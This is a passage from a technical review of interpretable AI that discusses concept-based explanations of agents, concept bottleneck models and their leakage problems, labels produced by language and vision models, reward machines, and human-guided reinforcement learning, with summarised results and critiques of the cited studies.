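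The second study measured how well people could play a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, a rule nobody told them. Participants first learned five concepts and took a quiz on them. Whenever they broke the rule during play, the game showed an explanation and started again. One group saw the missing concept, while the other saw a saliency map of what a trained agent would supposedly focus on, including the switch. The researchers discarded 12 of 60 responses because those participants did not report looking at the explanation.

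| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 43.78 seconds (± 12.59) | 35.87 (± 9.69) |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds (± 61.72) | 52.64 (± 11.11) |

Both differences are statistically significant. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, as stated in the appendix, times in the saliency group varied very widely, and a few very slow players may account for much of the difference in time. The difference in steps is smaller but less sensitive to such outliers.

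The concept explanation also came close to telling players the solution, whereas the map only showed them where to look. Words have this advantage over highlighting, and much the same advantage helped the learners in Sumers and colleagues' game. But no agent was playing, so the study shows that naming a precondition teaches people the rules of a task, not that they understood an agent's decisions.

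### Where errors enter

The researchers chose the concepts for the *Montezuma's Revenge* tests themselves, so those tests were unlikely to fail for lack of the right concept. For Sokoban, they had 13 students play the game and describe what mattered, which produced 25 concepts for one variant and 38 for the other. The researchers merged similar descriptions, discarded a few they couldn't understand, and wrote scripts to find examples. They kept the 18 and 32 concepts that came up often enough to train a classifier.

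Each of these steps can replace a user's concept with a researcher's. If a student says that the box is "stuck", the script applies the researcher's idea of "stuck". Dropping rare concepts is also risky, since a rare condition may explain an unusual failure.

Kambhampati and colleagues think that labels from crowdworkers are good enough for everyday words, but that in specialised fields the people who supply the concepts may also have to supply the examples. To spread the effort, they propose databases of concepts that many systems could share.

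Shared examples can mislead if they look different from the system's inputs. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained concept detectors on images of a different kind from those used in the task. The detectors were right 98% of the time on images like the ones they had trained on, but only 77% of the time on the task's images.

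Even perfect classifiers don't guarantee the right explanation. If the key-and-door vocabulary includes both "holding the key" and "no key on the floor", both concepts fit every sample, and the basic search may report either one. A user who is told that unlocking requires no key on the floor will wrongly expect it to fail in a building with two keys, when one is in hand and the other is still on the floor.

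The full version of the confidence formula would handle this fairly well, because in it *b* is the probability of a concept given the others in the same state. When the agent holds the only key, there is never a key on the floor, so *b* would be 1 and the evidence would leave *q* unchanged. But Sreedharan and colleagues treated concepts as independent in their experiments to simplify the calculations. "No key on the floor" could then reach a high confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. This matters in practice because many of the concepts the students listed were correlated, and some described the same thing.

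This also limits the method's ability to detect gaps in its vocabulary. If the list contained "no key on the floor" but not "holding the key", the search would find a surviving candidate and wouldn't report anything missing. Sreedharan and colleagues recognise a related danger, that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily confirm what they already believed.

The most serious limitation is that the method describes the agent's model of the task, not the process that chose the plan. For the agent that learned only to visit the left-hand corner, the layer would report that unlocking requires the key, which is true in the simulator but isn't why the agent went there. The method assumes that the agent reasons correctly with its model, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, an explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than it deserves. They say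 the method can still explain why one plan is better than another in such cases, however the agent arrived at its choice. That is useful to someone working out a plan with the agent, but much less useful to someone checking whether it will behave well elsewhere.

### Getting concepts and labels from other models

The *Montezuma's Revenge* classifiers each needed around 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones. Language models, and vision-language models that answer questions about images, can now do much of this work.

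*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gets its vocabulary by prompting a small language model, GPT-4o mini, for 25 visual concepts for each class of image. Each concept must be two or three words long and leave out the class name, and an automatic filter removes unsuitable ones. This is far quicker than a survey. But a language model lists what people generally associate with a class, which may not include what a particular classifier has learned to use. The fixed number is also arbitrary, since some classes surely need more concepts than others.

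A language model can also write the whole explanation. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses one to summarise the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents in prose. Experts found that the summaries captured the main points they would have made, without significant hallucinations, and users preferred them to video-style demonstrations. Such a summary covers more of an agent's behaviour than the answer to one contrastive question. However, the experts assessed the summaries as a group, while the method in *Bridging the Gap* tests each explanation against the agent's model before showing it.

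Labelling is the harder part to automate. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) turned symbolic statements into questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and had vision-language models answer them from images. GPT-5.2 answered 98% to 99% of the questions correctly in a world of coloured blocks, but only 65% to 82% in simulated household scenes, depending on how hard the tasks were. Even the best models were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, reachable or next to something else, though they did better on whether the agent was holding an object.

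*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models, which identified objects reliably but had much more trouble with the relations between them. Mistakes about objects also led to mistakes about relations. Later models may reduce these errors, but some of the difficulty comes from imprecise words. People can disagree about whether a cup is "next to" a plate, so a label that one user accepts may seem wrong to another.

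Small error rates matter a lot when a system acts on the labels. A single task in *ViPlan* could require up to 120 correct answers, and GPT-5.2 solved only 36% of the hardest block problems despite labelling 98% of the statements correctly. An explanation layer should tolerate errors better, because it combines evidence from many samples and one bad label does little harm.

Concept detectors can learn from imperfect labels only if the errors are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this with simple images of coloured and textured shapes. When they flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the detectors they trained still identified concepts with 98% accuracy, because the errors cancelled out. When they used labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accuracy fell to 56%. CLIP's mistakes followed patterns in the images, so the detectors learned them. The final classifications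 were nearly perfect in both cases, so anyone who checked only those would have missed the problem. CLIP may make fewer mistakes of this kind on everyday scenes, because such models learn mostly from photographs, which are unlike plain shapes on a white background.

The same weakness could make the search for a missing precondition fail. For example, a vision-language model might report "holding the key" whenever the agent faces the locked door, because keys and locked doors go together in its training data. When the agent fails to unlock the door without a key, the layer would record the key as present. "Holding the key" would then never become a candidate, however much sampling is done. Merler and colleagues found that some models strongly tended to answer "yes" to everything, which would remove correct candidates in the same way.

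A single accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, because the model might label the key correctly everywhere except at the door. Developers would have to check the labels separately for states where the action fails and states where it succeeds. They would need some correct labels for comparison, which a simulator can provide automatically. For a robot with a camera, a person would have to supply them, though probably far fewer than the hundreds per concept that the original classifiers needed.

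## How does an interface work when every decision passes through it?

The explanation layer that Sreedharan and colleagues built can show that unlocking a door requires a key, but not that the agent fetched the key for that reason. A *concept bottleneck model* addresses this by making each decision from named concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea after ordinary neural networks had become more accurate than early versions. The paper applied it to photographs of birds and X-rays of knees, but the output could also be a game-playing agent's next move.

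In the knee task, the model grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. An encoder, *g*, takes the X-ray *x* and outputs one value for each of ten concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. A predictor, *f*, takes those ten values and outputs the grade, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Since *f* never receives the X-ray, it can only use the ten values. Developers can turn almost any neural network into a model of this kind by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

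### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input *x*, the correct concept values *c* and the correct label *y*. One loss, *L*<sub>C</sub>, measures how far the predicted concepts are from *c*, and another, *L*<sub>Y</sub>, measures how far the predicted label is from *y*. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training chooses *g* to minimise *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) and, separately, chooses *f* to minimise *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*c*), *y*). The predictor learns from correct concept values, but has to work with predicted ones afterwards.
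- *Sequential* training chooses *g* in the same way and then chooses *f* to minimise *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*). The predictor can learn to discount a concept that *g* detects badly.
- *Joint* training chooses both together to minimise *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the names.

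| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The 112 bird concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, leave out more of the information needed to tell 200 species apart. Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost on the bird task, but by letting *g* adjust the concept values to suit the label.

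### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a smaller model uses three concepts to predict whether arthritis is severe, and its predictor is a logistic function with these invented weights:

probability of severe arthritis = σ(2 × spur + 3 × narrowing + 1 × calcification − 3.5)

The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>) turns any score into a probability. For one X-ray, the encoder outputs 0.9 for a bone spur, 0.8 for narrowing and 0.1 for calcification. The score is 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.1 − 3.5 = 0.8, so the model gives a 69% probability of severe arthritis.

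A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image. She changes 0.9 to 0. The score becomes 0 + 2.4 + 0.1 − 3.5 = −1.0, and the probability falls to 27%. The model doesn't need retraining, because it only recomputes *f*.

The same edit explains the prediction by showing that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the supposed spur, but it doesn't show what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. Changing the model's swelling value would then change its prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

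If a network predicts concepts alongside its label instead of computing the label from them, overwriting the concepts has no effect on the label. Its concept predictions may still be just as accurate.

### Simulated interventions

In the knee experiment, a script, not a radiologist, replaced predicted concept values with recorded ones, in a fixed order worked out on other X-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections and best after all ten, as expected of a predictor that had learned from correct values. Corrections helped less when *f* was a simple linear function, like the score in the worked example, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

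The bird experiment was more artificial because every bird of a species was given the same concept values. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority vote within each species. Correcting the concepts for a crow therefore gave the model the standard values for its species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a newer simulation of help from a user. Their model adds two concept layers to CLIP. One converts an image into concept values, and the other converts a class name into values for the same concepts. The model picks the class that best matches the image, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. In place of a user, a script slightly raised the value of every concept that an automatic object detector had labelled as present. The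 table gives the resulting accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, and on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used.

| What the script did | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Slightly raised the concepts labelled present | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Made the same change with the labels shuffled among concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |
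| Raised the concepts labelled present four times as much | 77.26% | 71.74% |
| Replaced all concept values with the labels | 49.41% | 58.64% |

The third row shows that the gain depends on raising the right concepts. But the labels seem to contain a hint about the answer, because the detector looked in each image only for the concepts that a language model had listed for the correct class, out of 4,751 ImageNet concepts. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues removed every concept that was not on the correct class's list. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, which is most of the gain from the intervention, although nobody had corrected a concept. They note that this test depends on the annotations and is not a way to use the model.

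Both simulations thus rely on correct labels that no user would have. A radiologist has only her own reading of the X-ray and has to decide which concepts are worth checking. The simulations don't show what happens when real people intervene.

The last row of the table also shows a problem with the design. The standard intervention, replacing a predicted value with the correct one, lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues explain that the yes/no labels discard how strongly each concept was present and mark any concept the detector missed as absent. If they are right, the classifier relied on more than whether each concept was present.

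### When a value carries more than its name

Researchers call the problem that Almudévar and colleagues described, in which a concept's value carries information beyond its name, *leakage*. It can spoil corrections as well as explanations. Suppose joint training leads the encoder to output 0.75 for bone spurs in mildly arthritic knees and 0.95 for spurs in severely arthritic ones. A radiologist would probably read the difference as confidence. If she confirms a real spur in a mild case by changing 0.75 to 1, the predictor receives the signal for a severe case, and its prediction gets worse even though her input was correct.

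Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the correct label for a concept, *Ĉ*<sub>i</sub> the model's value for it, and *Y* the correct answer to the task. *Task leakage* occurs when *I*(*Ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*) > *I*(*C*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*), meaning that the model's value gives more information about the answer than the correct label does. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the model's value gives more information about another concept than the correct label does.

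These quantities are hard to measure directly, so researchers also look for symptoms, such as a model getting worse when a script corrects its concepts. Koh and colleagues found that error rose slightly after correction in a jointly trained knee model with a very small λ.

Another test replaces the concept layer with random numbers. Many recent models multiply an image's features by one matrix to get concept values, and multiply those by a second matrix to get a class. If there are at least as many concepts as features, a random first matrix will almost always preserve all the information, and training can choose a second matrix that undoes the first. The model can then be as accurate as before although its concept names mean nothing, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses its concepts as named. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues call this the "linearity problem" in *Rethinking Concept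 Bottleneck Models* (2026), and say it lets recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely.

Researchers can also check whether the concept names are accurate. For 60 bird concepts, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether images with high values showed the named property. GPT-4o found the property in 67% of them, compared with 31% of randomly chosen images. The names are informative, but a user who took them at face value would often be misled.

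### Squeezing out the extra information

One remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and train the two parts independently, so that *f* cannot influence what *g* passes on. This lowers accuracy. In the bird tests in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), such a model identified 64.4% of species, compared with 70.8% for a jointly trained model that passed on probabilities.

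Galliamov and colleagues propose a penalty instead. They train the model to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *C*) + *I*(*C*; *Y*) − β*I*(*X*; *C*),

where *X* is the image, *Z* is the network's internal representation of it, *C* is the set of concept values and *Y* is the label. The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the representation and predict the label. The last penalises values that retain other details of the image, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

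On birds, the penalty raised the jointly trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. A score for leakage within single concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.00, but a score for leakage across the whole set of concepts fell only from 66 to 62. In simulated interventions, accuracy rose steadily as the script corrected more groups of concepts, whereas without the penalty, accuracy fell partway through. Accuracy rose more on aPY, a dataset of varied objects, where the same kind of model went from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On a dataset of animals, some models improved a little and others got slightly worse.

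The gains are better established than the explanation for them. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the concepts in basic bottleneck models kept less information about the images than the concepts in versions trained with the penalty. They conclude that the basic models discard useful information along with the noise. That may be right, but it means that the penalty did not simply remove extra information as intended.

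The remedy also can't supply missing concepts. When the researchers removed the half of the bird concepts that best predicted species, the leakage score for single concepts rose to 13.2 even with the penalty. A model trained to be accurate will encode information about the missing concepts wherever it can.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage should be controlled rather than eliminated, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model limited to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles, so an accurate model needs another route for the information.

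The main experiment again used birds, but with only 22 concepts. A model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A hybrid model, whose predictor received the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3%. The hybrid detected the named concepts about as well as the first model, and its accuracy still rose when a script corrected those concepts.

The hybrid responds to corrections because of how it is trained. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the predicted label after a script has replaced all the concept values with correct ones. This encourages the predictor to get its information about wing colour from the wing-colour value, because that is where the correct answer appears. Without this loss, large hybrids barely respond to corrections.

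Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The unnamed numbers must contain what the image reveals about the label beyond the named concepts (*sufficiency*), and information about each named concept must be in the part that a user overwrites (*localisation*).

This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence that it does no harm to explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga compares the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and finds that the hybrid shares 4.31 of them on average with the low-leakage model, while two training runs of the low-leakage model share 4.45. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. For at least a quarter of all the birds, the hybrid is right and the low-leakage model is wrong, and in many of those cases the 22 concepts probably did not determine the answer.

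Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a low-leakage model with the same incomplete list can't explain the missing part either. This is persuasive for a birdwatcher, who mostly wants the right species, but much less so for someone checking whether a medical model relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, since the unnamed numbers could encode that label. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this worry legitimate but sets it aside because any neural network can learn such shortcuts. But people adopt a bottleneck partly to rule out these shortcuts, so it seems fair to count their return as a drawback.

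Four months later, Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored a paper that qualifies the claim about corrections too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The earlier paper had already said that these two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the predictor. The new paper focuses on the usual case, in which a user corrects only a few concepts.

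The knee model shows how a partial correction can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose a patient with severe arthritis has a narrowed joint and calcification but no spur, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for a spur, 0.5 for narrowing and 0.9 for calcification. The false spur makes up for the underestimated narrowing, and the model gives a 67% probability of severe arthritis. If the radiologist removes only the spur, the probability drops to 25%. If she also sets narrowing to 1, it rises to 60%.

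Verghese and colleagues tested how common such harm is on average, using bird models with 50 named concepts and some unnamed numbers. They trained the models with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, then had a script correct the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting every concept helped slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty whenever one more correction increased the loss reduced this to 51.4%, made the remaining harm very small, and barely affected accuracy.

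Developers can use these methods to make leaky models respond much better to corrections, with little downside. The methods don't help users understand what the unnamed numbers mean.

### The price in accuracy

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) find the field's methods fragmented, so *What's in the Bottle?* surveys them and proposes a common taxonomy. The fragmentation makes accuracy figures hard to compare. In bird classification, the ordinary baseline model scored 82.5% in Koh and colleagues' paper, 91.9% in Galliamov and colleagues' and 84.5% in Shi and colleagues', so only comparisons within a paper show how much accuracy is lost by adding a bottleneck.

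The loss in accuracy is now small for some tasks. Shi and colleagues' model, trained on each dataset in turn, was 3.94 percentage points behind CLIP on average across seven datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 81.9% against CLIP's 83.9%. The gap was wider on birds, at 75.0% against 84.5%, but replacing CLIP's image encoder with a newer one, DINOv2, reduced it to about two points.

Accuracy falls much further when nobody has tailored the concepts to the task. With a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts and no training on the bird photographs, the model identified 36.3% of species, while CLIP identified 62.3%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the general vocabulary lacks the fine details that distinguish one bird from another. The gap in accuracy has not closed everywhere, since Galliamov and colleagues' best bird model, at 77.8%, was still 14 points behind their ordinary network.

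### The price in labels

Someone also has to label the concepts, which for 11,788 bird photographs and 112 concepts means about 1.3 million yes/no values. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra work may be modest in medicine, where a doctor has to look at each image anyway. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) still describes the expert labour as a barrier to wider use. Many developers now get concepts and labels from other models. Li and Huai's method estimates how uncertain such labels are and takes this into account during training.

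Shi and colleagues' checks show why the uncertainty matters. They generated a vocabulary for the same dataset five times, and the overlap between any two versions averaged only 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they matched concepts with similar meanings. When the object detector marked a concept as present, people who inspected a sample of labels agreed 90.7% of the time. But the training data treated every concept the detector had not looked for as absent. In a sample of such concepts that the model gave high values, 72.9% were visible.

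The detector was worst at relations. Given a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee, it might also accept "dog resting beside a frisbee". It accepted 97% of false phrases of this kind, while GPT-4o accepted 19%. Merler and colleagues' vision-language models had a milder form of the same weakness.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no concept list. A vision-language model describes each image in several captions, a program deletes any class names, and a separate classifier predicts the class from the text alone. The researchers identify which phrases mattered by deleting them and measuring the effect. They describe the design as leakage-free because the classifier never receives the image and its training cannot change the captions. This prevents extra information from being hidden in the decimals of concept scores. However, a captioning model that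 recognises a species could still choose words typical of descriptions of that species, whether or not they fit the bird in the picture.

### Language models with a bottleneck

Missing concepts are a greater problem for language. A radiologist can list ten things that matter in a knee X-ray, but nobody can list everything a text might be about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task requires but the listed concepts don't cover.

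The approach works best when the task is narrow. In a text bottleneck model, a language model scores a document on named concepts and a second model predicts the label from the scores. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used such models to classify news articles and predict restaurant review ratings. It replaced the second model with a few shallow decision trees, which were almost as accurate on news (88.8% against 89.6%) and could also rank the concepts most worth checking.

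In one review, a diner praised the food and service but wished the music were quieter. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review didn't mention. The trees ranked that concept in the first group to check, and correcting the group fixed the rating. The researchers annotated these examples themselves and chose reviews the model got wrong, so the test shows that the ranking is useful but not that an ordinary user would notice the error.

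Other designs relax the bottleneck. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model reads the concepts by name and predicts the label, so users can add or remove concepts as well as correct them. However, this makes the step from concepts to label much harder to follow than a weighted sum. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) drops the predefined list and lets the network learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. People would have to work out what those dimensions mean before using them as a symbolic interface.

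The most ambitious attempt is Steerling, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes as having more than 100,000 concepts, with a goal of millions. A longer list leaves less out, which should make leakage less likely. But nobody can read 100,000 values, so users would have to rely on a short selection for each output. Longer lists also make the linearity problem more likely, because it arises when concepts outnumber the underlying features. Developers would therefore need evidence that the concepts' names are accurate, and at this scale most of it would have to come from other models.

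## Do symbolic interfaces help a system learn faster?

A concept bottleneck gives people something to read and correct, but it requires a great deal of labelling and often makes the system somewhat less accurate. Symbols would be easier to justify if they also helped the system learn. People who say they do usually mean that symbols improve *sample efficiency*, so that a system needs fewer examples or trial runs to reach a given level of performance. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent may need millions of attempts, which is rarely practical outside a simulator.

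### Where the savings could come from

Suppose the key-and-door agent starts by acting at random. It picks up the key in one attempt out of 100, and when it has the key, it unlocks the door one time in 100, so it does both about once in 10,000 attempts. If only opening the door earns a reward, the agent has nothing to learn from until then. If picking up the key also earns a reward, the first reward comes after about 100 attempts. Even if the agent then needs 1,000 more attempts to learn to fetch the key reliably, it should first open the door after about 1,200. A third stage of the same difficulty would raise the number of attempts needed to a million without intermediate rewards, but would add only about 1,100 with them.

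People can also use symbols to tell a learner what to ignore. Twenty yes/no features can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or about a million, and an agent that learned about each combination separately would need at least that many experiences. If someone tells it that only "holding the key" and "facing the door" matter, four combinations remain. Neural networks generalise between similar situations, so this information would save them fewer experiences, but they can also generalise from the wrong features.

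A correction in words can carry more information than a reward. A reward that only marks success or failure gives the learner at most one bit per attempt, while a sentence that identifies one of a thousand equally likely causes of failure gives about ten bits, provided the learner can interpret it.

All of these gains in learning speed depend on knowledge acquired before the task began. A person who tells the agent to fetch the key has already solved much of the problem, and a language model learned to use the word "key" from an enormous amount of text. Few experiments hold this knowledge constant, which a fair test of symbols would require.

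### Reward machines

Paying an agent for each stage can backfire. If the agent gets a point whenever it picks up the key, it may learn to drop the key and pick it up again. A *reward machine* can prevent this by recording which stage the agent has reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one over a set of named events that the agent can detect. It has five parts:

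- *U*, a finite set of states, each of which represents a stage of the task
- *u*<sub>0</sub>, the state in which the machine starts
- *F*, the states in which the task ends
- δ<sub>u</sub>, a function that takes the current state and the latest events and returns the next state
- δ<sub>r</sub>, a function that returns the rule for calculating rewards in each state

In the paper's running example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations.

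| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with coffee and nothing for arriving without it. Its position alone doesn't determine its reward, so it has to choose its actions based on both its position and the stage of the task.

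This machine gives no reward for getting the coffee, so it doesn't yet provide the saving in the key-and-door arithmetic. Toro Icarte and colleagues test several ways to use it to speed up learning, and the most dependable is to add imaginary experiences. Suppose the agent wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary agent would learn only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But the machine's rules also determine what the same step would have earned at every other stage, so the agent can record that the step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying coffee. When the agent later finds the coffee, it already knows the way to the office.

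Another method trains a small policy for each move between stages, and a higher-level policy to choose among them. It learns quickly but is short-sighted. For example, the coffee-fetching policy goes to the nearest coffee, even if coffee slightly farther away is much closer to the office.

The machine can also generate small rewards for progress. With a discount of 10% per step, the agent gets 0.09 for each ordinary step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. Oddly, the same formula gives 0.9 or 1.0 for stepping on a decoration. This doesn't harm the final policy, because delivering the coffee now earns 2, and a theorem guarantees that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

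The first two methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every experiment. In the most striking result, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points. It averaged nine laps per episode with imaginary experiences and about six with separate policies. Without either method, it still did no better than acting at random after 30 million steps.

The ordinary learners in these comparisons also knew which stage they were in, so the gain came from using the machine's structure, not just from knowing the stage. The comparisons therefore isolate the effect of that structure unusually well, though the structure includes the knowledge of whoever wrote the machine. The methods would work equally well if the events had numbers instead of names.

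The benefits also depend on the task. When the robot had to pass four checkpoints and earned a large reward only at a fifth point, imaginary experiences did not reliably help, because most of them also contained no useful reward. Separate policies worked much better. Small rewards for progress helped in grid worlds but lowered performance in a world of moving balls. Even when the learner needs less real experience, it doesn't need less computation, because it has to process several experiences for every real step.

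*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports larger reductions in the number of samples needed. When the researchers supplied the reward machine, their method needed about a hundredth as many samples as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth. A version that had to discover the machine for itself needed about 160,000 samples in one test, while the alternatives needed at least 1.4 million. So a good part of the advantage came from a better learning method rather than from the symbols people supplied.

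Writing a reward machine takes expertise, which language models can partly replace. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses them to turn plain-language instructions into reward machines and to describe each stage in words, so that the agent can reuse what it learned on related tasks. This makes the approach easier to use, but any faster learning may then come partly from the language model's pretrained knowledge.

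The event detectors are a bigger difficulty. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "picked up coffee" in 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, there is a 63% chance of at least one false report, and a single one moves the machine to the wrong stage. Learning the machine from experience is also harder when the rewards are noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) point out that earlier learning algorithms assumed noise-free rewards, and propose one that allows for random variation. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) considers noise when running the machine as well as when learning it.

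### Pointing out what matters

A person who can't lay out the stages of a task may still know which objects matter. EXPAND, a method from Kambhampati's group, uses this knowledge to guide an agent that learns from pixels. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

1. After every few episodes, the system shows a recording of the agent's behaviour to a trainer.
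2. The trainer marks actions as good or bad, and indicates the relevant objects. An object detector outlines the candidates, so in a driving game the trainer only has to deselect the cars that don't matter.
3. The system makes several copies of each image in which everything except the relevant objects is blurred to a different degree.
4. Training pushes the network to value each action equally in the original and the blurred copies, so that it learns to ignore the background.

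In a simple taxi game and in *Pong*, EXPAND reached nearly optimal play with 35% fewer samples. In the driving game *Enduro*, it needed 80,000 samples to reach a score for which another method needed 120,000. But in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than good/bad feedback alone.

Most of these tests used a simulated trainer. An agent that had already mastered the game judged the actions, and hand-written code marked the objects. Only the *Enduro* tests used human trainers, for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with explanations, compared with 2,405 without, so explaining took little extra time. The agents still learned better with explanations, though each method had only three runs.

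Blurring the whole image didn't help, so EXPAND's advantage came from where it blurred. But the network receives only a box around some pixels, not the word "car", and a box drawn by hand would have the same effect. Object names make the advice easier to give, while the learner benefits from the human knowledge of what is relevant. The benefit also depends on how the learner uses that knowledge. When Guan and colleagues instead trained the network to match its attention to the trainer's boxes, it failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

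Names matter more in SERLfD, which is designed for demonstrations that can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose someone steers a robot arm to push a block into a yellow region on the right and a ring into a blue region on the left. The robot can't tell whether the colours or the positions mattered. The learners in Sumers and colleagues' game had the same problem with the pink circle.

In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2021) give a robot ten yes/no statements, such as "block at yellow" and "block at region 1". As the robot practises, a second network learns to weight these statements so that they help distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The colours swap places between episodes, so a robot that relies on position will sometimes fail, and the colour statements should gain weight. The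 robot receives the weights as extra input and can also get extra reward when a heavily weighted statement becomes true. For example, if "block at yellow" has a weight of 0.6 and changes from false (−1) to true (+1), the robot gets an extra reward of 1.2.

In three simulated robot tasks and a version of *Pac-Man*, agents with this help generally reached higher scores sooner and learned more steadily than agents with demonstrations alone. Giving the weights as input helped more than converting them into rewards. The help mattered less in the simplest robot task, where one of the standard algorithms already explored well enough. The results are learning curves from three runs each, with no single figure for the number of samples saved.

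The trained robots put more weight on colours than on positions, so the method seems to have resolved the ambiguity as intended. But experts had supplied a list that contained the right answer, along with detectors that depended on near-perfect object tracking. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the ordinary agents received the truth values of the statements. If they didn't, some of the advantage may have come from having ten extra accurate facts about the scene rather than from learning which of them mattered.

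### Learning by writing down lessons

Language models make it possible to give a learner advice that nobody has turned into boxes or formulas. GEPA, a method for improving the prompts of a language-model system, takes this further by having a model write the advice itself. The model's weights stay fixed, and all the learning goes into the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the following procedure:

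1. Start with a simple prompt, and run the system on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the system's reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements it missed.
3. Have a language model read all this, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the instructions.
4. Run the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score improves, test the prompt on a larger set of tasks and add it to a pool.
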